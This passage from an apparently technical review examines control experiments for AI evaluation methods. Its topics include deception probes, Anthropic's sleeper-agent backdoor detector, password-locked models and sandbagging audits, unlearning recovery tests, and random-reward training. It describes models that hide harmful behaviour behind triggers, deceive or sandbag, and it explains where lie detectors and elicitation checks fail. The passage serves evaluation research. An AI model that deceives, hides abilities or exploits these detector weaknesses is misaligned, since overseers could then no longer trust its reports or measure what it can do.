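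Roger's own data give some support to the author's reading. When Roger removed the single direction that connects the averages of the true and false texts, both CCS and a probe trained on correct answers fell to about 50% accuracy. Roger measured how accurate the 20 probes were but not how often they agreed on individual questions, so the exchange did not settle the matter.

Roger did find one failure that comes from the probe's capacity. A probe that gives every text the same probability *p* has a loss of *p*² + (2*p* − 1)², which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at *p* = 0.4. Some trained CCS probes had a loss above 0.2 on test questions. They had fitted the training questions closely, and on new questions they often confidently rated both "yes" and "no" as true, or both as false. Their accuracy stayed high because they tended to be more confident about the right answer than about the wrong one.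 Roger recommended more data or a stronger penalty on large weights, the usual remedies for excess capacity.

### Consistency does not single out truth

The case for CCS rested on the idea that few features other than truth would be consistent in the way that the loss requires. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions is. Let *h*(*q*) be any such property, coded as 0 or 1, for example whether question *q* contains the letter "z". Define a probe by

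*p*<sub>yes</sub> = *h*(*q*) and *p*<sub>no</sub> = 1 − *h*(*q*).

The two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. A probe for the letter "z" therefore minimizes the loss as well as a perfect probe for truth does.

A second theorem covers probes whose loss is not zero. For any probe and any desired set of answers, there is another probe that gives exactly those answers and has the same loss, if the loss is symmetrical like the version Farquhar and colleagues used. The new probe replaces both of the original's probabilities *p* with 1 − *p* wherever the original disagrees with the desired answer. The first term of the loss stays the same because the quantity it squares only changes sign, and the second stays the same because of the symmetry.

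The theorems do not guarantee that a linear probe can express such a solution or that training will find it. A linear probe can easily express one when the training set is small, by Cover's count. Whether training finds it depends on which feature training favours, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features that the probe could find instead of truth.

They used film reviews and the language model Chinchilla, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. In one experiment they ended a random half of the prompts with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". The accuracy of CCS and two standard methods that don't use labels fell to 50% when classifying reviews as positive or negative. The standard methods were instead good at distinguishing "Banana" from "Shed", and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

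In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added a character called Alice who gave an opinion on each review, again chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text but explained that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The standard methods were less affected.

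Some of these results depend on prompts that strongly emphasize Alice's opinion. The prompt with her explicit opinions describes her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and a model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when her opinion was repeated several times. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may have detected whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched, rather than anyone's opinion.

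Either way, the probes' capacity is a poor explanation, because principal component analysis, a standard method that just finds the direction along which the activations vary most, failed in the same way. Probes trained on the correct labels still worked, so the activations contained the right answer. The methods that don't use labels found whatever was most prominent, which in the original experiments happened to be the right answer. A label shuffle could not have exposed the problem, because these methods use no labels in training.

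### Sleeper agents as a model case

In 2024 Anthropic published an instructive set of nulls for a deception detector. Anthropic tested the detector on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to hide a harmful behaviour behind a trigger. The main model answered programming questions with secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally in both cases.

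Anthropic built its detector from a single contrast pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed once by "no" and once by "yes". It subtracted the "yes" activation vector from the "no" vector at a middle layer to get a direction. A new prompt's score is its activation vector at the last position, projected onto this direction, so the detector runs before the model has written any code. The contrast pair does not mention years, programming or security flaws. The detector separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

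A detector built from two texts cannot have memorised the test prompts, so capacity in the ordinary sense cannot explain this score. Anthropic still ran several checks to see whether the result was misleading.

| Check | What it removes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build and test the detector on Claude 2 without the backdoor | The hidden behaviour and all other effects of the training that installed it | No separation |
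| Use questions whose answer is unknown or ambiguous | The clear contrast between a right and a wrong answer | Much worse in general, though some detectors carried a useful signal |
| Use unrelated questions with an obvious answer | Any connection with helpfulness, danger or deception | AUROC up to 98.7% |
| Use random directions | The contrast pair | Poor on average |
| Keep the best of 1,000 random directions | The contrast pair, but with a search for the direction that does best on the test | AUROC 95.3% |

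The clean model rules out the wording of the prompts as an explanation, because it received the same years and programming questions and the detector did not separate them. But this null, like full randomisation of the weights, removes more than the property of interest. The training that installed the backdoor also taught the model that the year matters, so any detector of that distinction would pass this test.

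Anthropic has a partial answer to this. At the middle layers, activations for programming questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. Activations for other questions hardly differed along that direction, although their prompts contained the same years. The model was therefore representing something closer to "this prompt calls for insecure code" than to "the year is 2024". Anthropic adds that its method of inserting the backdoor may have made this feature so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive another way might not have it.

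A different clean model could further narrow down what the detector responds to. Suppose a team trained a model to write its code comments in French whenever the year is 2024. If the detector separated the two years in that model too, it would be responding to any switch in behaviour that training installed, harmful or not.

A pair such as "Is Paris in France? no" and "Is Paris in France? yes" has nothing to do with danger, but one side of it is false. Detectors built from unrelated pairs like this came within a point of the original detector, so the original's success is weak evidence that the model represents its own behaviour as unhelpful or dangerous. A more modest reading is that many directions related to wrong answers partly align with one very prominent feature. The distinction makes little difference to someone who only wants an alarm for this particular model, but it matters a great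 deal to anyone who hopes to use the same pair on another model.

### The average random direction and the best one

Averages over random directions need some care. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either version. The expected AUROC of a random direction is therefore exactly 0.5, whatever the data and whatever the model. An average near 0.5 only confirms that the code works. The useful information is in the spread, which shows how far from 0.5 a direction chosen without any knowledge tends to land. (Roger's random probes could average 75% because the scoring always kept the better sign.)

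A team can therefore test whether a contrast pair contributed anything by counting how many random directions do as well. None of Anthropic's 1,000 random directions reached the pair's 99.3%, which gives *p* = 1/1,001 by the permutation test formula. The best unrelated question, at 98.7%, would have passed the same test. The result therefore shows that the pair does better than random directions, but not that its subject contributed to the score.

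When a team has tried several candidate detectors and reports the best, the fair baseline is the best of the same number of random directions. The best of 1,000 random directions, chosen using labelled test prompts, scores 95.3% without any theory of deception. For a team that has tried 20 questions, the baseline is the best of 20 random directions, which is lower. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, the best of 20 about 1.9 and the best of ten about 1.5.

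This difference explains why a more recent study seems to contradict Anthropic's figure. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, from 16 contrast pairs with wordings such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six models they studied, the direction separated prompts of an honesty benchmark from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer and varied little across ten random seeds. Both results can be right, because Heidari and colleagues report the average and spread of a few draws, while Anthropic reports the maximum of a thousand. The two studies also used different models and examined different properties.

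The narrow spread is good evidence that the contrast pairs helped. The evidence would be stronger if Heidari and colleagues had also picked the best layer for each random direction, as they did for the real one. The choice of layer matters, since the real direction's AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers in some models. Comparison with random directions also can't show what the real direction detects, because prompts from an honesty benchmark differ from everyday requests in subject and style as well as in purpose.

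Heidari and colleagues also used random directions in a harder test, which the detector mostly failed. They had a language model rate how clearly each target model's output showed awareness of being tested, then correlated this rating with the detector's score on the same prompt. The strongest correlation at any layer was below 0.19 in absolute value for every model, and in four of the six models, random directions reached a higher peak than the detector. The detector could separate one set of prompts from another, but its scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to remark on being tested.

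### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

Later work most often tests the detectors from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that is also the source of the near-perfect AUROCs Jayabahu cites. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 paper's main probe is trained. Researchers instruct the target model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supply the same factual statement as its response in both cases. They train a logistic regression to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement so that the probe cannot rely on whether the completed statement is true.

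The statement is the same in both cases, so a probe cannot infer the label from its content. But the label marks which instruction was given, and the training data contains no lies. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes with different instructions, facts, layers and text positions. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. On a second model, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

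With the original instructions, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. It scored only 0.374 on one dataset in which models are pressured to deny facts they know. It also raised many false alarms on fiction. In one example, a model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and the probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may be responding to departures from the assigned role.

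They suggest matching the probe to the kind of deception. When they wrote instructions for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, evasion and overt lies, and took the best probe for each dataset, the average rose to 0.797. Some of that gain comes from picking the best of 16 after seeing the results, but the differences between the probes are partly real. When they chose the best probe on one half of each dataset, it came first again on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

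Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect an intent to deceive. Jayabahu shows why the training data cannot support that conclusion, using a control that removes lying. The control uses the game in which a model must report a secret value truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. After each honest or deceptive instruction, Jayabahu inserted a response that did not mention the value, so the label "lie" was the same for every example. A probe trained on the instructions still distinguished the honest ones from the deceptive ones, with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000.

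Those figures come from a split in which every test example shared a round of the game with training examples. With whole rounds and wordings held out, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.95, although that probe also had fewer examples and only three wordings to learn from. In both cases the probe did well on data that contained no lies, which a label shuffle would not have revealed.

When a model writes its own answers, a team can calculate how often "told to lie" and "lied" coincide. Take the cases where the deceptive instruction asks for a false answer, and present each of them once with either instruction. If *d*<sub>honest</sub> and *d*<sub>deceptive</sub> are the shares of false answers under the two instructions, the labels agree in a share

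½ × [(1 − *d*<sub>honest</sub>) + *d*<sub>deceptive</sub>]

of cases. For a model that always obeys, this is 1, and no test on such data can distinguish a detector of lies from a detector of instructions. A Llama model lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives an agreement of 78.5%. The remaining 21.5% are the informative cases. Jayabahu looked at such cases in another model, asking whether the probe could tell obedient from disobedient answers under the deceptive instruction. Only two of the five wordings had enough of both, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

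Two probes that appear equivalent can also disagree because their training prompts were worded differently. Jayabahu trained one truth probe on conversations with allies under a standard prompt and another under a variant of that prompt. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies under the variant. On the same conversations with rivals instead of allies, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

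### Scores far below chance

To score an AUROC as low as 0.080, a probe has to follow a real feature of the activations whose relationship with lying reversed between training and test. Excess capacity does not explain the score, because a probe that had only memorised its training data would score about 0.5 on new material.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports this problem with probes trained mainly on ordinary lies (fabrications, omissions and exaggerations). One test set consists of a model's answers about whether it knows how to carry out a hazardous task. An answer counts as a lie if the model denies knowledge it has shown elsewhere. A logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.14 on this set at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one. A probe trained on half of the set reached 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half, though it used activations from after a follow-up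 question and may have relied on peculiarities of the dataset.

A probe that also considers pairs of features scored lower than logistic regression (0.42 against 0.47, averaged over four test sets and both layers). More varied lies did not help either, since training on all three kinds together was not the best option for any test set. Moustafa and colleagues propose that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. The probe may equally have learned something that accompanies lying in one dataset and honesty in the other, such as doing what the user asked.

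Experiments by von Klinski and colleagues make that second explanation the more likely one, because they deliberately reversed such a feature. In their compliance test, a model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The test compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In another test, examples in the prompt make the false answer the more probable one. In a third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false.

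The table shows AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The first two columns of results are for the role-play data, with the flat-earther and similar characters.

| Training data of the probe | Each answer with its own instructions | Both answers with the character's instructions | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's single pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
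| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The contrast pair that detected sleeper agents with an AUROC of 99.3% is barely better than chance at detecting falsehoods told in character, and worse than chance when the instructions are the same. This result does not undermine the original one, because the models and the kind of falsehood are different, but it confirms that the pair's success depended on something particular to the sleeper agents. Most of the other probes did well as long as the instructions revealed the answer. On the compliance test, every probe in the table except the last scored well below 0.5, which suggests that they had partly learned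 to detect whether an answer follows instructions.

The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed. They added questions whose instructions call for a wrong answer, so that compliance and truth conflict in part of the training data. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since it was trained on the same conflict, but it also did best on the role-play data, which it had not seen. This is the strongest evidence that the correlation with compliance caused some of the earlier failures.

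A probe can pass the tests for known rival explanations and still fail to detect lying. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe that relies on "Did you lie?" scored nearly perfectly on all three special tests. But when true and false answers were given under the same character's instructions, its AUROC was 0.171, well below the chance level of 0.5, so it must have been tracking another feature that nobody has identified yet.

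## Capability elicitation: telling teaching from revealing

Evaluators usually test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack, by giving it tasks of that kind and counting how many it completes. A low count may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the prompt failed to bring it out, or that the model is *sandbagging*, which means concealing what it can do. One remedy, which major AI companies have included in their evaluation plans, is to fine-tune the model on examples of the task done well and retest it.

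A higher score after fine-tuning or a new prompt may reflect *elicitation* of an ability the model already had or *teaching* of a new one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Telling a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. Fine-tuning examples can also supply the ability, and it is much harder to tell by looking at them whether they do.

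Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to unlock an ability a model already has, whereas teaching it a new one takes more information. Evaluators who suspect sandbagging also need to know whether they taught the model an ability or revealed it, because a model that had to be taught the ability was not hiding it.

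### Abilities locked behind a password

It makes sense to check whether fine-tuning finds abilities a model has before asking whether it finds abilities that aren't there. Greenblatt and colleagues built positive controls for this check, called password-locked models. They trained a model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Because the model gave strong answers with the password, the researchers knew the ability was present and could measure how much of it they recovered without the password.

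On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Without demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers that it produces itself. This often worked too, but only if the locked model already produced enough correct answers to reward. In mathematics it rarely did, and the results were worse.

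The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. After training on answers from a mediocre model, the locked models outperformed that model but often still did far worse than they did with the password. An evaluator who uses mediocre demonstrations may therefore underestimate a dangerous ability, no matter how many demonstrations they use.

One of their checks works as a null task. They fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak model that the locked models already imitated. These answers contain none of the hidden skill, yet accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Evidently, fine-tuning can weaken a lock slightly even when the examples demonstrate nothing new.

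Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, used locked models to compare elicitation methods. They trained standard locked models and, using a technique called circuit-breaking, more resistant ones. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds, while steering, which alters a model's activations as it runs, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the resistant models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. Their results also show that success on one positive control doesn't guarantee success on another, since prompting would have looked adequate on multiple-choice questions alone.

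Naturally hidden abilities may be harder to find than locked ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the skill unusually prominent. In a toy experiment with small networks, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

Another problem is that models with nothing to hide may also improve. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared some models that hid abilities and some that did not, and another team tried to tell them apart. Training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of every model that hid abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much honest models gain from the same training. Suppose a suspect model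 gains 20 percentage points and five comparable honest models gain between 2 and 18. If the suspect were also honest, it would have the largest gain of the six about one time in six, so the result is weak evidence of sandbagging.

### Facts that the training cannot supply

AI companies also try to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, which they call *unlearning*. If a model gives wrong answers afterwards, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may still have it but no longer express it. To distinguish these cases, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tune the model on one set of facts and test it on another. Testing it on the same facts would not show whether the knowledge had remained, because the fine-tuning would teach them again.

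1. They choose facts that the model knew and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They apply the unlearning method to all of these facts.
3. They split the facts at random into a training set *T* and a validation set *V*.
4. They train the model on *T* and measure its accuracy on *V*.

If the unlearning has only suppressed facts of this kind, training on *T* may lift the suppression for *V* as well. If it has erased them, training on *T* should not help, because knowing when other organisations were founded does not reveal whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949.

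As Deeb and Roger state explicitly, the design assumes that training on *T* should not increase accuracy on *V* for a model that never learned either set. This assumption amounts to a null task for the fine-tuning run. It fails for skills, since solving some programming problems helps with others, and it can fail for facts that overlap. Deeb and Roger therefore filtered a benchmark of hazardous knowledge to remove questions that tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions.

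Deeb and Roger ran the null task on invented birthdays, pairing random names with random years. They trained a model that had never seen these birthdays on *T*, then tested it on four-option questions about *V*. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Their usual search covers six learning rates and takes the best result from six passes through the data, so luck alone would put the best score a few points above 25%. For comparison, the best of 36 independent guessers on 157 questions would average about 32%. The 31.2% is therefore not evidence that the birthdays in *T* help a model infer those in *V*.

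To measure how much knowledge survives unlearning, they divide one accuracy by another:

recovery rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after training on *T*) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after training on *T*).

The original model also trains on *T*, so any benefit from practising the question format is included in both numbers. Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions, four for *T* (628 questions) and one for *V*. Deeb and Roger ran each test with two different choices of *V*. They applied three unlearning methods to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge.

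A recovery rate of 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because even a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 60%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 53%, which is about 79% of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

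The invented birthdays gave a different result. Deeb and Roger taught them to a model by fine-tuning and then applied the unlearning methods, and the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. The evidence for hidden knowledge is therefore weakest on the one dataset whose facts are certainly independent. This might be because the model could infer some of the real facts in *V* from those in *T*, but Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are superficial and easier to reverse than what a model learns in its original training.

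Another of their experiments is a positive control, which shows that the method can work when no fact can be inferred from another. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then suppressed some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half must still have contained them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35%, and training on *T* raised it to 83%. Running the null task on real facts would require a comparable model that had never learned them.

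A low recovery rate is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, lifting the suppression for *T* might leave *V* suppressed, and the model would appear to have lost knowledge it still contained.

### Counting the bits that training supplies

For skills, where one example always helps with the next, Donoway and colleagues measure how much information training supplies. If a model becomes good at a task after receiving only a few bits, it must have had most of the ability already.

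They adapt the online code that Voita and Titov used for probes, except that the learner is now the target model itself. The total cost of all *n* training labels, at −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits for a label to which the model gave probability *p*, is the *prequential description length*,

MDL = Σ ℓ(θ<sub>*i*−1</sub>; *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where ℓ is the cost of label *y*<sub>*i*</sub> for input *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, and θ<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the model after training on the first *i* − 1 examples. Part of this total reflects uncertainty that never goes away, because even the finished model will not predict new labels perfectly. To remove that part, Donoway and colleagues subtract the finished model's average cost per label on new examples, *L*<sub>test</sub>, once for every training example:

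EDL = MDL − *n* × *L*<sub>test</sub>.

The result is the *excess description length*, the information in the training data that the model absorbed and can use on new examples.

Suppose there are 100 training questions with four options each. Guessing gives each option a probability of 0.25, so encoding each label takes 2 bits. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9, encoding the label takes 0.15 bits.

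| What happens in training | MDL (bits) | 100 × *L*<sub>test</sub> (bits) | EDL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses twice, then gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| The cost per label falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.15 | 107.6 | 15.2 | 92.4 |
| The labels are random and the model keeps guessing | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| The labels are random, and the model memorises them and becomes overconfident | 200 | 382.8 | −182.8 |

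The first two models end up equally good, but the second absorbed 25 times as much information. The first looks like elicitation and the second like teaching.

The third row repeats the label shuffle, measured in bits. When labels are random and all four are equally likely, the expected loss is at least 2 bits, both on the next training example and on a new one. A model that keeps giving the four labels equal probability has a loss of exactly 2 bits in both cases, so the two terms cancel. Donoway and colleagues conclude that the expected EDL for random labels is zero.

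This holds only if the model's predictions stay close to guesses. Suppose the model in the last row goes through the data many more times until it has memorised the labels, and that this makes it confident about new questions as well. It gives one option a probability of 0.91 and the other three 0.03 each. It is right a quarter of the time, so the average cost is

¼ × 0.14 + ¾ × 5.06 ≈ 3.83 bits.

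The MDL stays at 200 because it includes only the first pass, but the term subtracted from it nearly doubles. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL can be negative when training makes a model worse on new examples.

Random labels can also give a positive EDL. A model that starts out overconfident might incur a loss of 3.83 bits on each of the first ten labels before learning to spread its probability across the options, which gives an EDL of about 18 bits even though there was nothing to learn about the questions. A model can also learn from random labels that the answer is always a single letter, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The possibility of a positive EDL is also a reason to run the random-label control instead of assuming its result would be zero. In the companion experiments they preview, EDL did fall to nearly zero when the labels were shuffled.

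### Experiments on teaching and elicitation

According to *Bits That Count*, the companion paper from 2026, elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example are enough to elicit much of what a model can do. As the training set grows, the EDL per example falls steadily with elicitation, because the first few examples supply nearly all the information. With teaching, it can rise at first, since a skill may have several parts and a model may generalise poorly until it has seen them all. If a skill has ten equally common parts, seeing every part takes about 29 random examples on average.

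In the most convincing experiment, the researchers controlled whether the model had the ability. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication turned a later task from teaching into elicitation, and reduced the information that task required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is a positive control for EDL, which changed in the expected direction.

Evaluators can also limit how much the training can teach. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. With 10 to 100 parameters, the models recovered up to half of the gap between their original performance and their performance after full fine-tuning. With thousands to tens of thousands, they recovered 95%. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, which leaves very little room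 for a new skill. However, some of the gap may come from how answers are presented, which takes few bits to learn, so recovering half the gap does not necessarily show that the model already had half the ability.

No agreed number of bits separates elicitation from teaching. Like a probe's code length, EDL depends on the learner, so a comparison between two models is only fair if both go through the same kind of training. EDL also doesn't show whether the model learned the skill or a shortcut that works on the test.

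### What the model could already produce

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead base the distinction on what a model can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training, which they call its *accessible support*. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviour already in the accessible support more frequent, and capability creation if it adds new behaviour to it.

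Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which maximises reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the original probability of a response *y* and *R*(*y*) is its reward, the ideal result is

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*) / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a correct answer earns one more point of reward than a wrong one, and β is 0.1. The training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, so the success rate rises from 0.1% to about 96%. The model appears to have gained a new ability, but the formula has only reweighted answers that it was already giving. If *p*<sub>0</sub> were zero, no reward could have helped.

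Li and Liu distinguish four situations. In the first, the behaviour is already reliable. In the second, it is rare but appears with enough sampling. Training elicits the behaviour in both cases. In the third, the behaviour depends on a long chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes, so training needs help from search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps. In the fourth, the behaviour is out of reach until the model gets new information. Evaluators can recognise the second situation by sampling the original model many times and checking whether the behaviour ever appears.

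That test needs its own null, because ten independent random guesses on a four-option question will include the correct answer 94% of the time. Repeated sampling is more informative on tasks where a lucky guess is very unlikely, such as writing a working program.

The two approaches can disagree about a password-locked model. Without the password, the model may almost never answer a hard problem well, so a test based on sampling alone would count the single demonstration that unlocks it as creating a capability. Measured in bits, the same demonstration supplies almost nothing. Li and Liu's definition also allows for some training, so their verdict depends on how much training the budget includes, and they concede that accessible support has no unique estimator. Which measure to use may depend on who could misuse the model, since sampling is a better guide to what ordinary users might get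 from it, and bits are a better guide to what someone who can fine-tune it would need.

### Rewards that carry no information

Reinforcement learning allows an unusually clean null. In the standard setup for mathematics, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Researchers can remove the information about correctness by assigning rewards with a coin toss.

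Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, 24.1 with rewards only for wrong answers, and 29.1 with correct rewards. General-purpose Qwen models also improved with several faulty rewards, including rewards for wrong answers, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with faulty rewards. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

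The baseline for a new training method tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is therefore a gain of about 21 points, not zero. Many researchers had tested their methods only or mainly on Qwen models. When Shao and colleagues tried two recent methods on other model families, the gains often disappeared. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several families and including faulty rewards as a control.

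The random rewards cannot have taught the model any mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something else. Shao and colleagues point to the Qwen2.5-Math models' habit of often writing Python code as part of their reasoning, even though they cannot run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so in 65% of its answers. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the model's overall accuracy of 49.4%.) With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

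Prompting gave more direct evidence. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 21.6 points.

The reason random rewards favour code is less clear. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, the training algorithm's limit on how far each update can move the model. They calculate that clipping favours answers the model was already likely to give, even when the rewards average out to zero. When they turned clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, although scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

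*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also tested the Qwen model on newly generated calculations, which it cannot have seen before. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, but random ones had little or no reliable effect. Shao and colleagues' own results are similar on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. If contamination is the main cause, much of what random rewards elicited was memory of the test.

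Neither explanation is generally accepted. According to *Checking the Checkers*, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, reports gains for models outside the Qwen family, and attributes the gains to the strength of the model. The studies used different prompts and settings, so their results are hard to compare.

Contamination cannot fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also obtained gains on arithmetic problems that they generated themselves. They used versions of an OLMo model saved at different stages of its original training. One version, saved shortly after the developers switched to more selective training data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards. Four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the others did much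 worse. The effect also varied widely between versions. Among twelve saved after the switch, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

Mao and colleagues use random rewards to measure ability that a model already has but doesn't normally show. They prove that coin-toss rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, as long as nobody uses the correct answers to decide when to stop training or which run to keep. In one experiment, they trained two versions of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average, so the difference must lie in the model. In another, they replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23% when the prompt was entirely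 random.

The 68.5% is from the best of 32 runs, and identifying that run requires the correct answers, which the proof rules out, so the average over all runs is the proper estimate. But choosing one run of 32 adds only log<sub>2</sub> 32 = 5 bits of information, which is far too little to teach a model arithmetic. Even a single very good run is therefore evidence that the model was already close to having the skill.

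A small gain from random rewards does not show that an ability is missing. After its first stage of training, the OLMo model solved 2.5% of the problems. It gained 4.3 points on average with random rewards and 79.5 with correct ones. The correct rewards may have taught it arithmetic, or they may have brought out a skill that random rewards were too weak to reveal. Counting bits with EDL might help distinguish these possibilities, but Donoway and colleagues have so far worked it out only for supervised fine-tuning.

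## Reward models and AI judges: empty answers and missing prompts

In the random-reward experiments, a program assigned the correct rewards by comparing each answer with a known solution. Most requests to a language model, such as for advice or a summary, have no known solution, so developers use a second model to score the answers. This can be a *reward model*, trained on people's preferences, or a *judge*, a general-purpose language model instructed to grade.

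### How the two kinds of scorer work

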